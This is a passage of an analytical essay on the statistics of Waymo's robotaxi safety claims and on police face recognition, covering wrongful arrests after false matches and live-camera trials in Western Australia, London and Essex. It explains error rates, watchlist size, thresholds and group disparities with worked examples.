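(human crashes ÷ human miles) / (Waymo crashes ÷ Waymo miles),

and its meaning depends on which human miles the company uses. They should come from the same cities and kinds of road, since driving on a freeway and driving downtown carry different risks. Differences in reporting matter too. Police records miss many minor crashes between human drivers, while federal rules require Waymo to report even small ones, so a simple count would make Waymo look worse. The company also chooses when and where its cars drive. If it avoids storms that people drive through, the comparison makes Waymo look better unless the human figure leaves out those storms too.

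These headline figures also lack a margin of error. If human drivers would have had 65 serious crashes over the same miles and Waymo's cars had 5, the ratio would be 13. If crashes are independent random events, the 95% confidence interval for a count of 5 runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so the true ratio could be from about 6 to 40. Even the lower end would be a large improvement, so uncertainty of this size would not refute Waymo's claim.

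The assumption that crashes are independent deserves more suspicion for a robot fleet than for human drivers. When one driver misreads a row of cones, drivers elsewhere are unaffected, but Waymo's cars share the same software. The 13 construction-zone incidents in the June recall fell on three days, with one, five and seven cars. If incidents arrive in such groups, the variance of their total exceeds that of independent incidents by the factor

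(1² + 5² + 7²) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 75 / 13 ≈ 5.8,

so the margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide. None of these incidents was a crash, and crashes may be less clustered. But a fault that all the cars share could cause several crashes on the same day.

### Miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that even a very large mileage says little about them. Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate λ per mile, independently of one another. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

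e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

In 2013 the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is lower, it would have to drive

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million. If Waymo's 170 million miles had included no deaths at all, the upper bound would still be about 1.8 per 100 million. Another 105 million miles would take about a year at the pace of October 2025, and less with today's larger fleet.

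Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can show much sooner that it has reduced them. That is a good reason to judge Waymo by injury crashes for now, though a fleet that causes few injuries might still have an unusually high share of fatal crashes.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but Waymo changes its software many times a year. The school-bus fault came with one such release, so miles driven before it could not have revealed the fault. If Waymo counts only encounters since its latest change, passing 1,000 stopped buses without a violation would show that the violation rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation.

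### A good average with a fault inside it

A fleet's overall crash rate, like the share of pedestrians that the hypothetical detector finds, depends on how often each situation occurs, so a serious fault in a rare situation may barely change it. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, or 400 times a week. If the cars wrongly pass 5% of these buses, they commit 20 violations a week. If one violation in 10,000 leads to a car hitting a child, the fault causes about one such collision every ten years, which a comparison of overall crash rates would not reveal.

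The same numbers are a strong argument against banning the whole service, since replacing the cars with human drivers may cause more deaths than it prevented. But the fault still matters, and Waymo can keep most of the benefit while it repairs a specific fault or keeps cars away from the situations in which it occurs. California's regulator took this approach when it barred the cars from freeways and left them on city streets. The overall record helps to answer whether robotaxis should replace human drivers at all, but not whether they are ready for a particular kind of road.

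Well over half of the 170 million miles in the crash record also date from before Waymo began freeway rides, since it passed 100 million miles in July 2025, four months before those rides started. Those earlier miles provide little evidence about how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, where Waymo has since reported at least 24 incidents. TNW argues that construction zones are common on American freeways, and that a service that cannot reliably detect them was not ready for freeways.

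Waymo's average crash rate could also hide a higher rate in new cities. According to TNW, Waymo planned to expand to more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo, where traffic keeps to the left and many signs differ from those in the US. If its cars had one injury crash per million miles over 170 million miles, then drove 10 million miles in new cities at four times that rate, the total would be 210 crashes in 180 million miles, or 1.17 per million. The published average would rise by only 17%, although people in the new cities would face four times the risk. Separate figures for each city would show this, but they would have wide margins of error at first because the cars would have driven few miles there.

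## Police face searches from surveillance footage

Police face searches are a fair test of the claim that human review catches a system's errors. A detective can check a face match for weeks before asking a judge for an arrest warrant, while a driverless car has only seconds to act on what its software detects. In the American cases described here, police jailed innocent people even though evidence that could have cleared them usually existed before the arrest.

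### From a face to a similarity score

Developers train a face encoder on several photographs of each of many people. They adjust it until it produces similar lists of numbers for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. The encoder can also be used to compare photographs of people who were not in its training data. In police work, the list of numbers for a face is usually called a template.

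In a search, the software scores how closely the probe image's template matches that of every picture in the gallery. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is suing over one of the arrests. According to its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the software may resize or enhance the probe image before comparing it, and can return dozens or even hundreds of candidate faces.

A common similarity score is the cosine, which the runtime monitors also use. It ranges from −1 to 1, but a vendor can display it on any scale. If −1 is shown as 0% and 1 as 100%, a cosine of 0.70 becomes "85%" and a cosine of 0.86 becomes "93%". Other products use a scale from 0 to 1,000.

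The chance that both pictures show the same person depends not only on the score but also on how clear the probe image is, how many people are in the gallery and whether the culprit is one of them. A score of 93% therefore does not mean a 93% chance that they show the same person. Police do not always make this distinction. In Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are".

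### What a poor picture loses

Gallery images are mostly mugshots and driver's license photos, which show a face from the front in good light. Probe images often come from surveillance cameras, so the search compares a poor image with a good one.

The number of pixels between the eyes is a useful measure of detail in a face image. People's pupils are about 63 millimetres apart, so with 90 pixels between them, each pixel covers 0.7 millimetres of the face. With 15 pixels, each covers 4.2 millimetres, and much of the difference between one person's nose or mouth and another's is smaller than a single pixel. Blur has a similar effect because it mixes neighbouring pixels. Video compression saves space partly by discarding fine detail.

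Turning the head by 30 degrees shrinks distances across the face by roughly 13% and hides part of one side. Shadows can also hide features, and they add edges that come from the lighting, not the face. An encoder trained on many turned or shadowed faces can compensate for some of these changes, but by the data processing inequality, it cannot recover a detail that the camera never recorded. Enlarging the picture adds pixels but no information about the person, and enhancement software may fill in missing details with features that faces commonly have.

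### Accuracy on mugshots

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs the best-known test of face searches. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* describes an edition that used 26.6 million well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, 3.2 million webcam images, 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs, and 200,000 side views.

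Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that in February 2023 an algorithm from the company Idemia correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces in the mugshot category. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of NIST's latest round. But a detective can't learn from a ranking how often the top algorithm fails on a shadowed face from a shop camera.

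NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributes the low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. It warns that accuracy declines with other kinds of pictures and documents this for webcam and unposed ones. A later edition (NIST, 2021) showed that algorithms also miss more people the more time passes between two photographs. For that edition, NIST removed pictures that did not belong in the test, such as faces on T-shirts and in tattoos, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. The correction was reasonable, but like the repeated ImageNet test, it shows how much a score depends on the choice of pictures.

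NIST also distinguishes two kinds of search, identification and investigation. In identification, the operator sets a similarity threshold and the software drops all candidates below it. In investigation, the threshold is zero, so the software returns the best candidates, however weak, for a person to examine. Investigation is less likely to miss the culprit, but it returns candidates even when the culprit is not in the gallery. A figure such as 99.88% does not cover that situation, because a correct match is possible only when the person is in the gallery.

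Errors can also vary between groups. In a 2019 study, NIST found that many algorithms confused two different people more often when both were Black or Asian than when both were white, although some one-to-many algorithms showed little difference. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Action News Jax that most people known to have been wrongfully arrested are people of colour, with Black people the largest group. The sheriff's office rejects any assumption that the technology discriminates by skin tone. The arrests alone cannot show whether it does, because they also depend on whom police search for and whose pictures are in the gallery. A force could find out for its own software by measuring false matches separately for each group on footage like its own.

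### Ten false matches in a gallery of ten million

Even a tiny error rate produces many errors when one search makes millions of comparisons. Let N be the number of people in the gallery and f the chance that a stranger's picture scores above the threshold. The expected number of false matches is N × f. In an invented example with one false match per million comparisons,

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 false matches per search.

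If the errors are independent, only about one search in 22,000 returns no false matches. Florida's shared police gallery, FACES, held over 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU. At the same error rate, a search there would return about 38 false matches, though some of these might show the same person. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false matches but makes the software miss more culprits. Some British forces use live cameras to check passers-by against a watchlist, which involves a much smaller gallery but far more probe images.

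A face search that returns a ranked list always puts someone at the top, even if everyone on the list is innocent. Suppose police run 100 searches and the culprit is in the gallery of stored photos in only 50 of them. A perfect algorithm would put the culprit first in those 50 searches and an innocent person first in the other 50, so no encoder could make the top match right more than half the time.

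Large galleries also make poor probe images more dangerous. In another invented example, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Strangers' scores average 0, while the culprit's average 8 with a good probe image and 5 with a poor one. The table shows how often the culprit gets the highest score when he is in the gallery.

| Culprit ranked first (%) | 10,000 people | 10 million people |
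|---|---|---|
| Good probe image | Over 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Poor probe image | 86 | 38 |

With ten million people, the highest-scoring stranger typically scores about 5.3, above the culprit's average score with a poor image. A developer who tested only good images would report 99.6% and not discover the 38% for poor images. The strangers at the top of the list also closely resemble the culprit, because the search ranks people by resemblance.

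### Robert Dillon and a photograph of a screen

Late on 2 November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The fullest account of the case consists of allegations by the ACLU, which represents Dillon.

An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The suspect's face in these photos was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen can also add glare and distort colours. The ACLU believes that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these photos for the search, although the police had access to the video. The sergeant reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". According to the ACLU, he did not tell the investigating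 officer how many other candidates there were, how they scored or how poor the images were.

The officer called Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. About ten weeks after the incident, police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager but not to the girl. The manager was certain Dillon was the man, though she had been busy that night and had not followed everything the man said to the girl.

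Other evidence pointed away from Dillon. The manager had described the man as a regular customer, which was unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. License plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. This is weak evidence by itself, since he could have come in another car. The ACLU alleges that the officer left both facts out of the warrant application, along with Dillon's denial. The suspect had apparently ordered through an app or online, but police never requested the order records, which might have identified him.

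A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges and authorities wiped his record, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026). Action News Jax reports that the reasons were similar to those in the case of Jalil Richardson, where evidence showed he was hundreds of miles from the crime.

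### Jalil Richardson and two mistaken witnesses

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket parking lot and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) reports that police obtained surveillance video of the lot and a copy of the seller's fake Georgia ID. The sheriff's office ran a face search with the footage. In Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his*, the wife of Richardson, the Charlotte man who says he was misidentified, recalls officers telling her that he was an "85% match".

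The buyer and his brother had spent about half an hour with the seller, and both picked Richardson from a set of photographs. Prosecutors considered the match and the two identifications enough for probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest.

Richardson had been at work in Charlotte, North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville. His employer's time records cleared him, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. By then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. He says that before seeking the warrant, nobody tried to find out whether he had been in Florida. Asking his employer would probably have exposed the mistake.

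In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported another case involving the same sheriff's office. The 38-year-old man, whom Payne calls "Nick", also lost $45,000.

### Angela Lipps and the picture on a fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake IDs to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI's face-search software, which returned a social-media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee.

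Fargo's detectives received this lead and "assumed wrongly" that the surveillance pictures had also gone through the search, as the police chief at the time admitted in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. He also pointed out that the picture on a fake ID need not show the person using it. If the thief used a photograph of Lipps, the software recognised her correctly and the police were wrong about what the match proved. If the picture showed someone else, the software made a false match. The published accounts do not establish which happened, so this case is weaker evidence of a bad representation than it first appears.

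A careful comparison with the bank footage could have exposed either mistake. Lipps's lawyers allege that the woman in the footage had a different face and build and lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. Biometric Update's early report, *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, describes the officer's check as a basic comparison with Lipps's social media and driver's license photo. The software had already identified Lipps as similar to the suspect, and the officer apparently gave the resemblance more weight than the differences.

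US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. She was released on 24 December, 163 days later, after her lawyer produced bank records that showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the mistaken warrant may not be the reason for every day she was held. She was, however, jailed in North Dakota because of the warrant, and she says she had never visited the state.

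### Why a line-up can repeat the error

In Jacksonville, the police treated the witnesses' identifications as confirmation of the match. The ACLU argues that a photo line-up built around a software match mostly repeats the software's mistake. The software selected the candidate because he resembles the culprit. Police then place his picture among those of people who resemble him, but who usually look less like the culprit than he does. An honest witness who looks for the most similar face is therefore likely to choose him.

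Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence. The odds that the candidate is guilty change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(witness picks him if guilty) / P(witness picks him if innocent).

Suppose the candidate has a 10% chance of being guilty after the search, and a witness picks a guilty man from a line-up 70% of the time. If an innocent candidate were no more similar to the culprit than the other people in the line-up, the witness might pick him 7% of the time. One identification would then raise the chance of guilt from 10% to 53%, and two independent ones would raise it to 92%. If an innocent candidate is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, one identification raises the chance of guilt only to 13%, and two independent ones raise it to 18%.

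These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Richardson's two witnesses added less than the prosecutors assumed. Their half hour with the seller probably gave them a better memory of his face than a passer-by's, but a good memory helps less when the photograph shows a lookalike. Police could make the test fairer by choosing other faces that resemble the culprit in the footage, so that an innocent candidate doesn't stand out.

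Time sheets, bank records and phone locations are much better checks because they do not depend on what the suspect looks like. A lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been near the crime.

### When human review works

West Fargo's police had the same software match on Lipps as the other department but declined to seek charges because no separate evidence supported it, according to her lawsuit as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Human review can therefore stop a false match from becoming an arrest if police require separate evidence.

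Just asking a person to look at the faces again is a weaker safeguard. The ACLU cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional facial examiners on simulated search tasks. Those tasks may be harder than typical police searches, but ordinary detectives lack the examiners' training. A high match score can also make reviewers less critical, an effect known as automation bias. Schools that use cameras to detect guns also rely on people to check the alerts, but those reviewers have far less time to decide.

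A case in Reno, Nevada, shows how strong this bias can be. In September 2023, a casino's face recognition system flagged Jason Killinger as a man banned from the casino. Killinger carried several IDs in his own name, including a driver's license with his photograph. The police officer trusted the software and explained the IDs away by suspecting that Killinger had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. He arrested Killinger on his supervisor's advice. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that the match had needed corroboration.

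### Was the match only a lead?

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says it used face recognition only to develop a possible suspect in Richardson's case, and that the two identifications and "other information" led to the warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters had earlier said he would "probably kick" out of his office any detective who offered him a match as probable cause. That is the right policy, but the only other investigative step Reason found in Richardson's case was the line-up, and Richardson's picture was in it because of the face recognition search.

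A detective can follow many police departments' rules and still build a case entirely on one face match. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls search results "strictly investigative leads", but according to the ACLU, it does not specify how to judge a probe image, what evidence officers need before a line-up, or what they must tell a judge about the search.

Fargo acknowledged in its answer to Lipps's lawsuit that it had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the city denies that its detective relied on the match alone or presented it as a positive identification. In December 2026, the city asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The police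 department has stopped using leads from West Fargo's system and added oversight.

The best defence of these searches is that leads can be useful even if most are wrong. If one name in five is right and each takes an hour to check against work or bank records, a detective needs five hours on average to find a culprit who might otherwise escape. Searches have identified criminals, including the man who killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland in 2018. Police searched for his face because he would not cooperate and fingerprint results were slow. But they already had him in custody and could take a clear photograph, so this case is weak evidence of how well searches work with a grainy frame of an unknown person.

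Weighing the benefits of face searches against the harm would require a police force to publish how many searches it ran, how many produced a lead, and how many of those leads ended in a conviction, a dropped case or nothing. The force should also report results for clear and poor probe images separately, because a high success rate with clear images could hide a low one with surveillance footage.

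### How many wrongful arrests

By June 2026, the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested since 2019 after false face matches. In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. In September 2026, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police use of technology, put the number of known cases at 16 or more.

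These counts are minimums. Kimberlee Williams's arrest in June 2021 became public only in April 2026, so other arrests from recent years may still come to light. An ACLU lawyer says police sometimes deliberately leave their use of AI out of their notes, and a defendant who doesn't know about the search cannot challenge it. Courts may also seal or erase the records of people they clear, which makes the cases harder to find.

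No one can calculate an error rate from these cases either, because the total number of searches is unknown. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate in ten thousand searches than in ten million. Even a low rate would not excuse an arrest that police could have prevented with one call to an employer.

### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled on what a face match can justify. The case began on 30 August 2024, when a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent check at a bank in Florence. The camera recorded his face clearly, but a clear view does not guarantee a correct identification. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, a search linked the image to a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. The detective concluded that both showed the same man, for reasons that are not in the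 record.

Osorio lived in Nebraska and had been at work there. Police arrested him in Florida on 9 January 2025 and took him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he made bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May. The detective had written in the criminal complaint that he found the mugshot with "investigative tools", and did not disclose that this meant a face search.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. As quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, he rejected the detective's claim to qualified immunity, which protects officials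 from personal liability unless they violated a clearly established right.

The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that Osorio's allegations were true. The detective denies wrongdoing, and other courts do not have to follow a district judge. The ruling also may not cover the Jacksonville arrests, since police there could argue that the witnesses corroborated the match. Detroit and Indiana have a stricter rule against arresting someone based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. That rule would have required the Jacksonville officers to find something else against Dillon and Richardson, such as evidence that either man had been in the city.

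## Live face recognition in public places

In live face recognition, cameras on or near a police van capture the face of everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a small gallery of people the police are looking for. It raises an alert only if the best match reaches the similarity threshold. By contrast, a detective who searches for a face after a crime compares one picture, often a poor one, with a gallery that may hold millions of faces.

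The small watchlist makes live systems safer in one respect, because each passer-by is compared with fewer faces and is less likely to be mistaken for someone else. Police also know the name of the person they are looking for, so someone stopped by mistake can often clear it up on the spot by showing identification. But almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist, so even a tiny error rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones. Officers also have only seconds to compare the faces before the person walks on.

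### Nine errors in Western Australia

From 22 June to 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia deployed such cameras 100 times at 43 locations. The results appear in Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The system scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, and police made 122 arrests. There are two ways to turn the nine errors into a rate:

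9 / 1,380,882 scans = 0.00065%

9 / 292 alerts = 3.1%

The police publish the first figure, the chance that a scan leads to a false alert. A passer-by can use it to see how unlikely she is to be flagged by mistake. An officer deciding whether to stop someone needs the second figure, the chance that an alert is wrong. The gap between the two was much the same after three months, when Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gave the police's interim count of eight incorrect alerts. Those eight were 0.0009% of 905,117 scans, but 3.8% of 209 alerts.

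The share of alerts that are wrong also rises when fewer people in the crowd are on the watchlist, just as a larger share of a fog monitor's alarms are false when fog is rare.

At the Perth Royal Show, the system raised 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, or one per 15,000, compared with one per 4,200 in the rest of the trial. If false alerts were as common per face at the show as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 were wrong. That would be about 10% of alerts instead of 3%, even with the same error rate per face.

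Neither rate counts the wanted people who walked past unnoticed, and a system could avoid false alerts entirely by never raising an alert. The 283 correct alerts imply that the software missed about 35 people if it recognises 89% of those on its watchlist, or about 275 if it recognises 51%. Both percentages come from British tests of another company's software, so these estimates only show how uncertain the number of missed people is.

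Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who wants to judge the face recognition trial by how many of the 122 arrests end in conviction. He argues that if half did not, the error rate would be 50%. The conviction rate would help show whether the arrests were justified, but not whether the software recognised the right people, because a court can acquit someone the cameras identified correctly.

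### Counting the people a camera misses

To measure misses, researchers have to know who walked past. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, used video of 401 volunteers recruited from actors' agencies and the police cadets. In 2022 the volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff and made almost 4,000 walks past the cameras.

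The laboratory first used this video to test software from the Japanese company NEC for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) reports a test of Essex Police's software on the same video. The laboratory added the volunteers' photographs to a watchlist of about 180,000 police custody pictures to measure the hit rate. It then removed the volunteers' photographs to measure false alerts, so that any alert for a volunteer was an error.

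| Threshold | False alerts, 1,800 pictures (estimate) | False alerts, 18,000 pictures (estimate) | False alerts, 180,000 pictures (measured, %) | Watchlist members recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 830 | 1.20 | 93.8 |
| 50 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.52 | 91.7 |
| 55 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.17 | 89.3 |
| 60 | Under 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 86.7 |

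NPL calculated the estimates for smaller watchlists. The expected number of false matches is proportional to the number of pictures, as in a search of a police gallery, so a watchlist one hundredth the size should produce about one hundredth as many false alerts.

Essex Police uses a threshold of 55 and watchlists of around 2,000 pictures, so the most relevant figure is 1 in 57,000. That figure is based on only seven false alerts, from three people. The measured rate of 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

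The 89% hit rate is probably too favourable. NPL compared the volunteers with photographs taken the same day, while police watchlists can contain pictures that are years old. Every test day was bright and sunny. The volunteers were also told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, whereas a wanted person who notices the van can look down or turn back.

Even on these sunny days, the hit rate varied from 84% to 93%. On Oxford Street it was 84% on 7 July and 91% a week later. Different volunteers took part on different days, which may explain some of the variation, but a force that tested on only one of those days would have got a misleading figure.

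### Which groups get the false alerts

At threshold 55, the software recognised 94% of the Black men and 86% of the white men on the watchlist, a difference that was not statistically significant. The three people with false alerts were an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man, too few to establish a difference between groups.

Lower thresholds produced enough errors to compare groups. At a threshold of 45, the false-alert rate was 3.5% for Black volunteers, 5.0% for Black women and 0.1% for white volunteers. NPL considers the software equitable at 55 and above, but not at 50 with 18,000 pictures, because the estimated rate for Black women is then about 1 in 375, above the limit of 1 in 1,000 suggested in British police guidance.

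The groups may still face unequal risk at a threshold of 55, even though the difference there was not significant. The software computes the same scores whatever the threshold, and Black volunteers' faces scored high against strangers' pictures more often than white volunteers' did. A higher threshold excludes most of those high scores, which greatly reduces the number of people harmed, but the few false alerts that remain may still be unevenly spread across groups. A force that scans millions of faces would need to publish its false alerts by group.

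The guideline of 1 in 1,000 is also very loose for a live system. At that rate, the Western Australian trial would have produced about 1,400 false alerts alongside its 283 correct ones, so five out of six alerts would have been wrong.

### Why Essex paused its cameras

Essex Police began regularly deploying live face recognition in August 2024 and commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to test the system. The researchers had 188 actors walk past the force's vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants on the watchlist than others.

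The force paused its use of the cameras after receiving these results. It had last deployed them on 26 August 2025, but the public learned of the pause only in March 2026, from an audit by the data-protection regulator.

False alerts were very rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with only a quarter of the participants. If every participant were equally likely to be misidentified, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with NPL's results at lower thresholds.

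The hit rates differed far more. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the system recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist in the Cambridge test in Chelmsford, against 89% in the NPL test, with the threshold at 55 both times. The light, the position of the cameras or the reference photographs could explain some of the gap. Essex's independent Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the force to bring the two teams together to find an explanation. Until there is one, the Cambridge figure is the better guide to Essex, because it comes from the force's own vans and streets.

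The studies also supported different thresholds. Cambridge suggested one below 55, which would accept weaker correct matches and so help the groups that the software recognises less often. In NPL's data, lowering the threshold to 45 narrows the gap between Black and white men from about eight points to five. But it also produces seven times as many false alerts, and most of the extra ones involve Black people. One threshold cannot fix both disparities, so the better remedy is an encoder that represents all groups equally well.

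Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that the force asked the police's chief scientific adviser to interpret the results. He calculated that lowering the threshold from 55 to 51 would recognise 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, and he doubted the change was worthwhile. The false-alarm figure seems to apply to 180,000 pictures. Scaled down to a watchlist of 2,200 and a typical Essex crowd, it still means roughly three extra false alerts for each extra correct one. Essex kept the threshold at 55, had the supplier adjust the software and resumed deployments in April 2026.

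### What else can invalidate a test

NPL found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts. Together with the rule for watchlist size, this gives

F(N, T) ≈ F(N₀, T₀) × (N / N₀) × 2^(−(T − T₀) / 3.5),

where F is the false-alert rate for N pictures at threshold T, and N₀ and T₀ are the settings in the test. If a force enlarges its watchlist from 1,800 to 18,000 pictures, it gets ten times as many false alerts. To cancel that out it would have to raise the threshold from 55 to about 67. The hit rate would then be lower than the 83% that NPL measured at 63.

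NPL's test results support a threshold only for the software it tested. Essex's earlier impact assessment promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", but that setting came from NPL's test of NEC's software, which is not the product Essex uses. The current version, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), acknowledges that a threshold is specific to its software. Police in Western Australia also cite the British testing, but NPL tested NeoFace V4, and Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* reports that the police use NeoFace M40. The police call their threshold conservative but don't give its value.

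False alerts depend on a watchlist's contents as well as its length. According to Essex Police, poor-quality watchlist pictures caused all four false alerts in its first 76 deployments, and the system now rejects such pictures. NPL used similar numbers of Asian, Black and white faces on its watchlist, but a real list with a larger share of one group may produce more false alerts for innocent passers-by from that group.

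Moving the camera changes the pictures. From higher up, it captures more of people's foreheads and less of the rest of their faces, and in a dense crowd people block one another from view. These changes affect both hits and false alerts, but the formula cannot predict by how much, so a police force would have to repeat the test with the camera in its new position.

Even the number of faces scanned can be uncertain. For the same 76 deployments, Jennings gives 2,586,230 faces and the force's website gives "more than 108,000". With four false alerts, the rate is one in about 650,000 scans by the first count and one in 27,000 by the second. The website's number is probably a mistake, because recent deployments average about 17,600 faces each. The share of alerts that were false, about 1%, does not depend on this count.

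### Shaun Thompson and his brother

On 23 February 2024, a live face recognition system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest, according to the summary of the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

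An average error rate understates Thompson's risk. The rule for watchlist size does not account for close relatives, who often look alike. As long as his brother's picture is on the list, Thompson could set off the same false alert whenever he passes a camera. An officer who compares the two faces sees the same resemblance, so human review is weakest in this kind of case.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. It found that the policy sets clear limits because it allows only three kinds of deployment, specifies who can go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

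The ruling provides little evidence about the technology's reliability. The judges stressed that they were not assessing its merits, and they refused to admit expert reports on its reach and effectiveness. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. The policy dates from September 2024, seven months after the officers stopped Thompson, so the court did not decide whether the earlier rules were adequate. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) considers the questions this narrow challenge left unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal was planned.

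### Are street trials the right evidence?

Police can argue that supervised trials in real streets are better evidence than any laboratory test, because the crowd, light, cameras and watchlist are real. Officers also check each alert before they act. In Western Australia, an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Officers there spoke to the nine people wrongly flagged, and the police commissioner said that none was arrested.

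The results have also improved a great deal. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that only eight of 42 matches were correct in six early trials by the Metropolitan Police. In Western Australia, 283 of 292 matches were correct. According to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, the Home Office connects live face recognition with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. Those arrests show that the cameras find people the police want, but not how many other people the cameras wrongly flagged.

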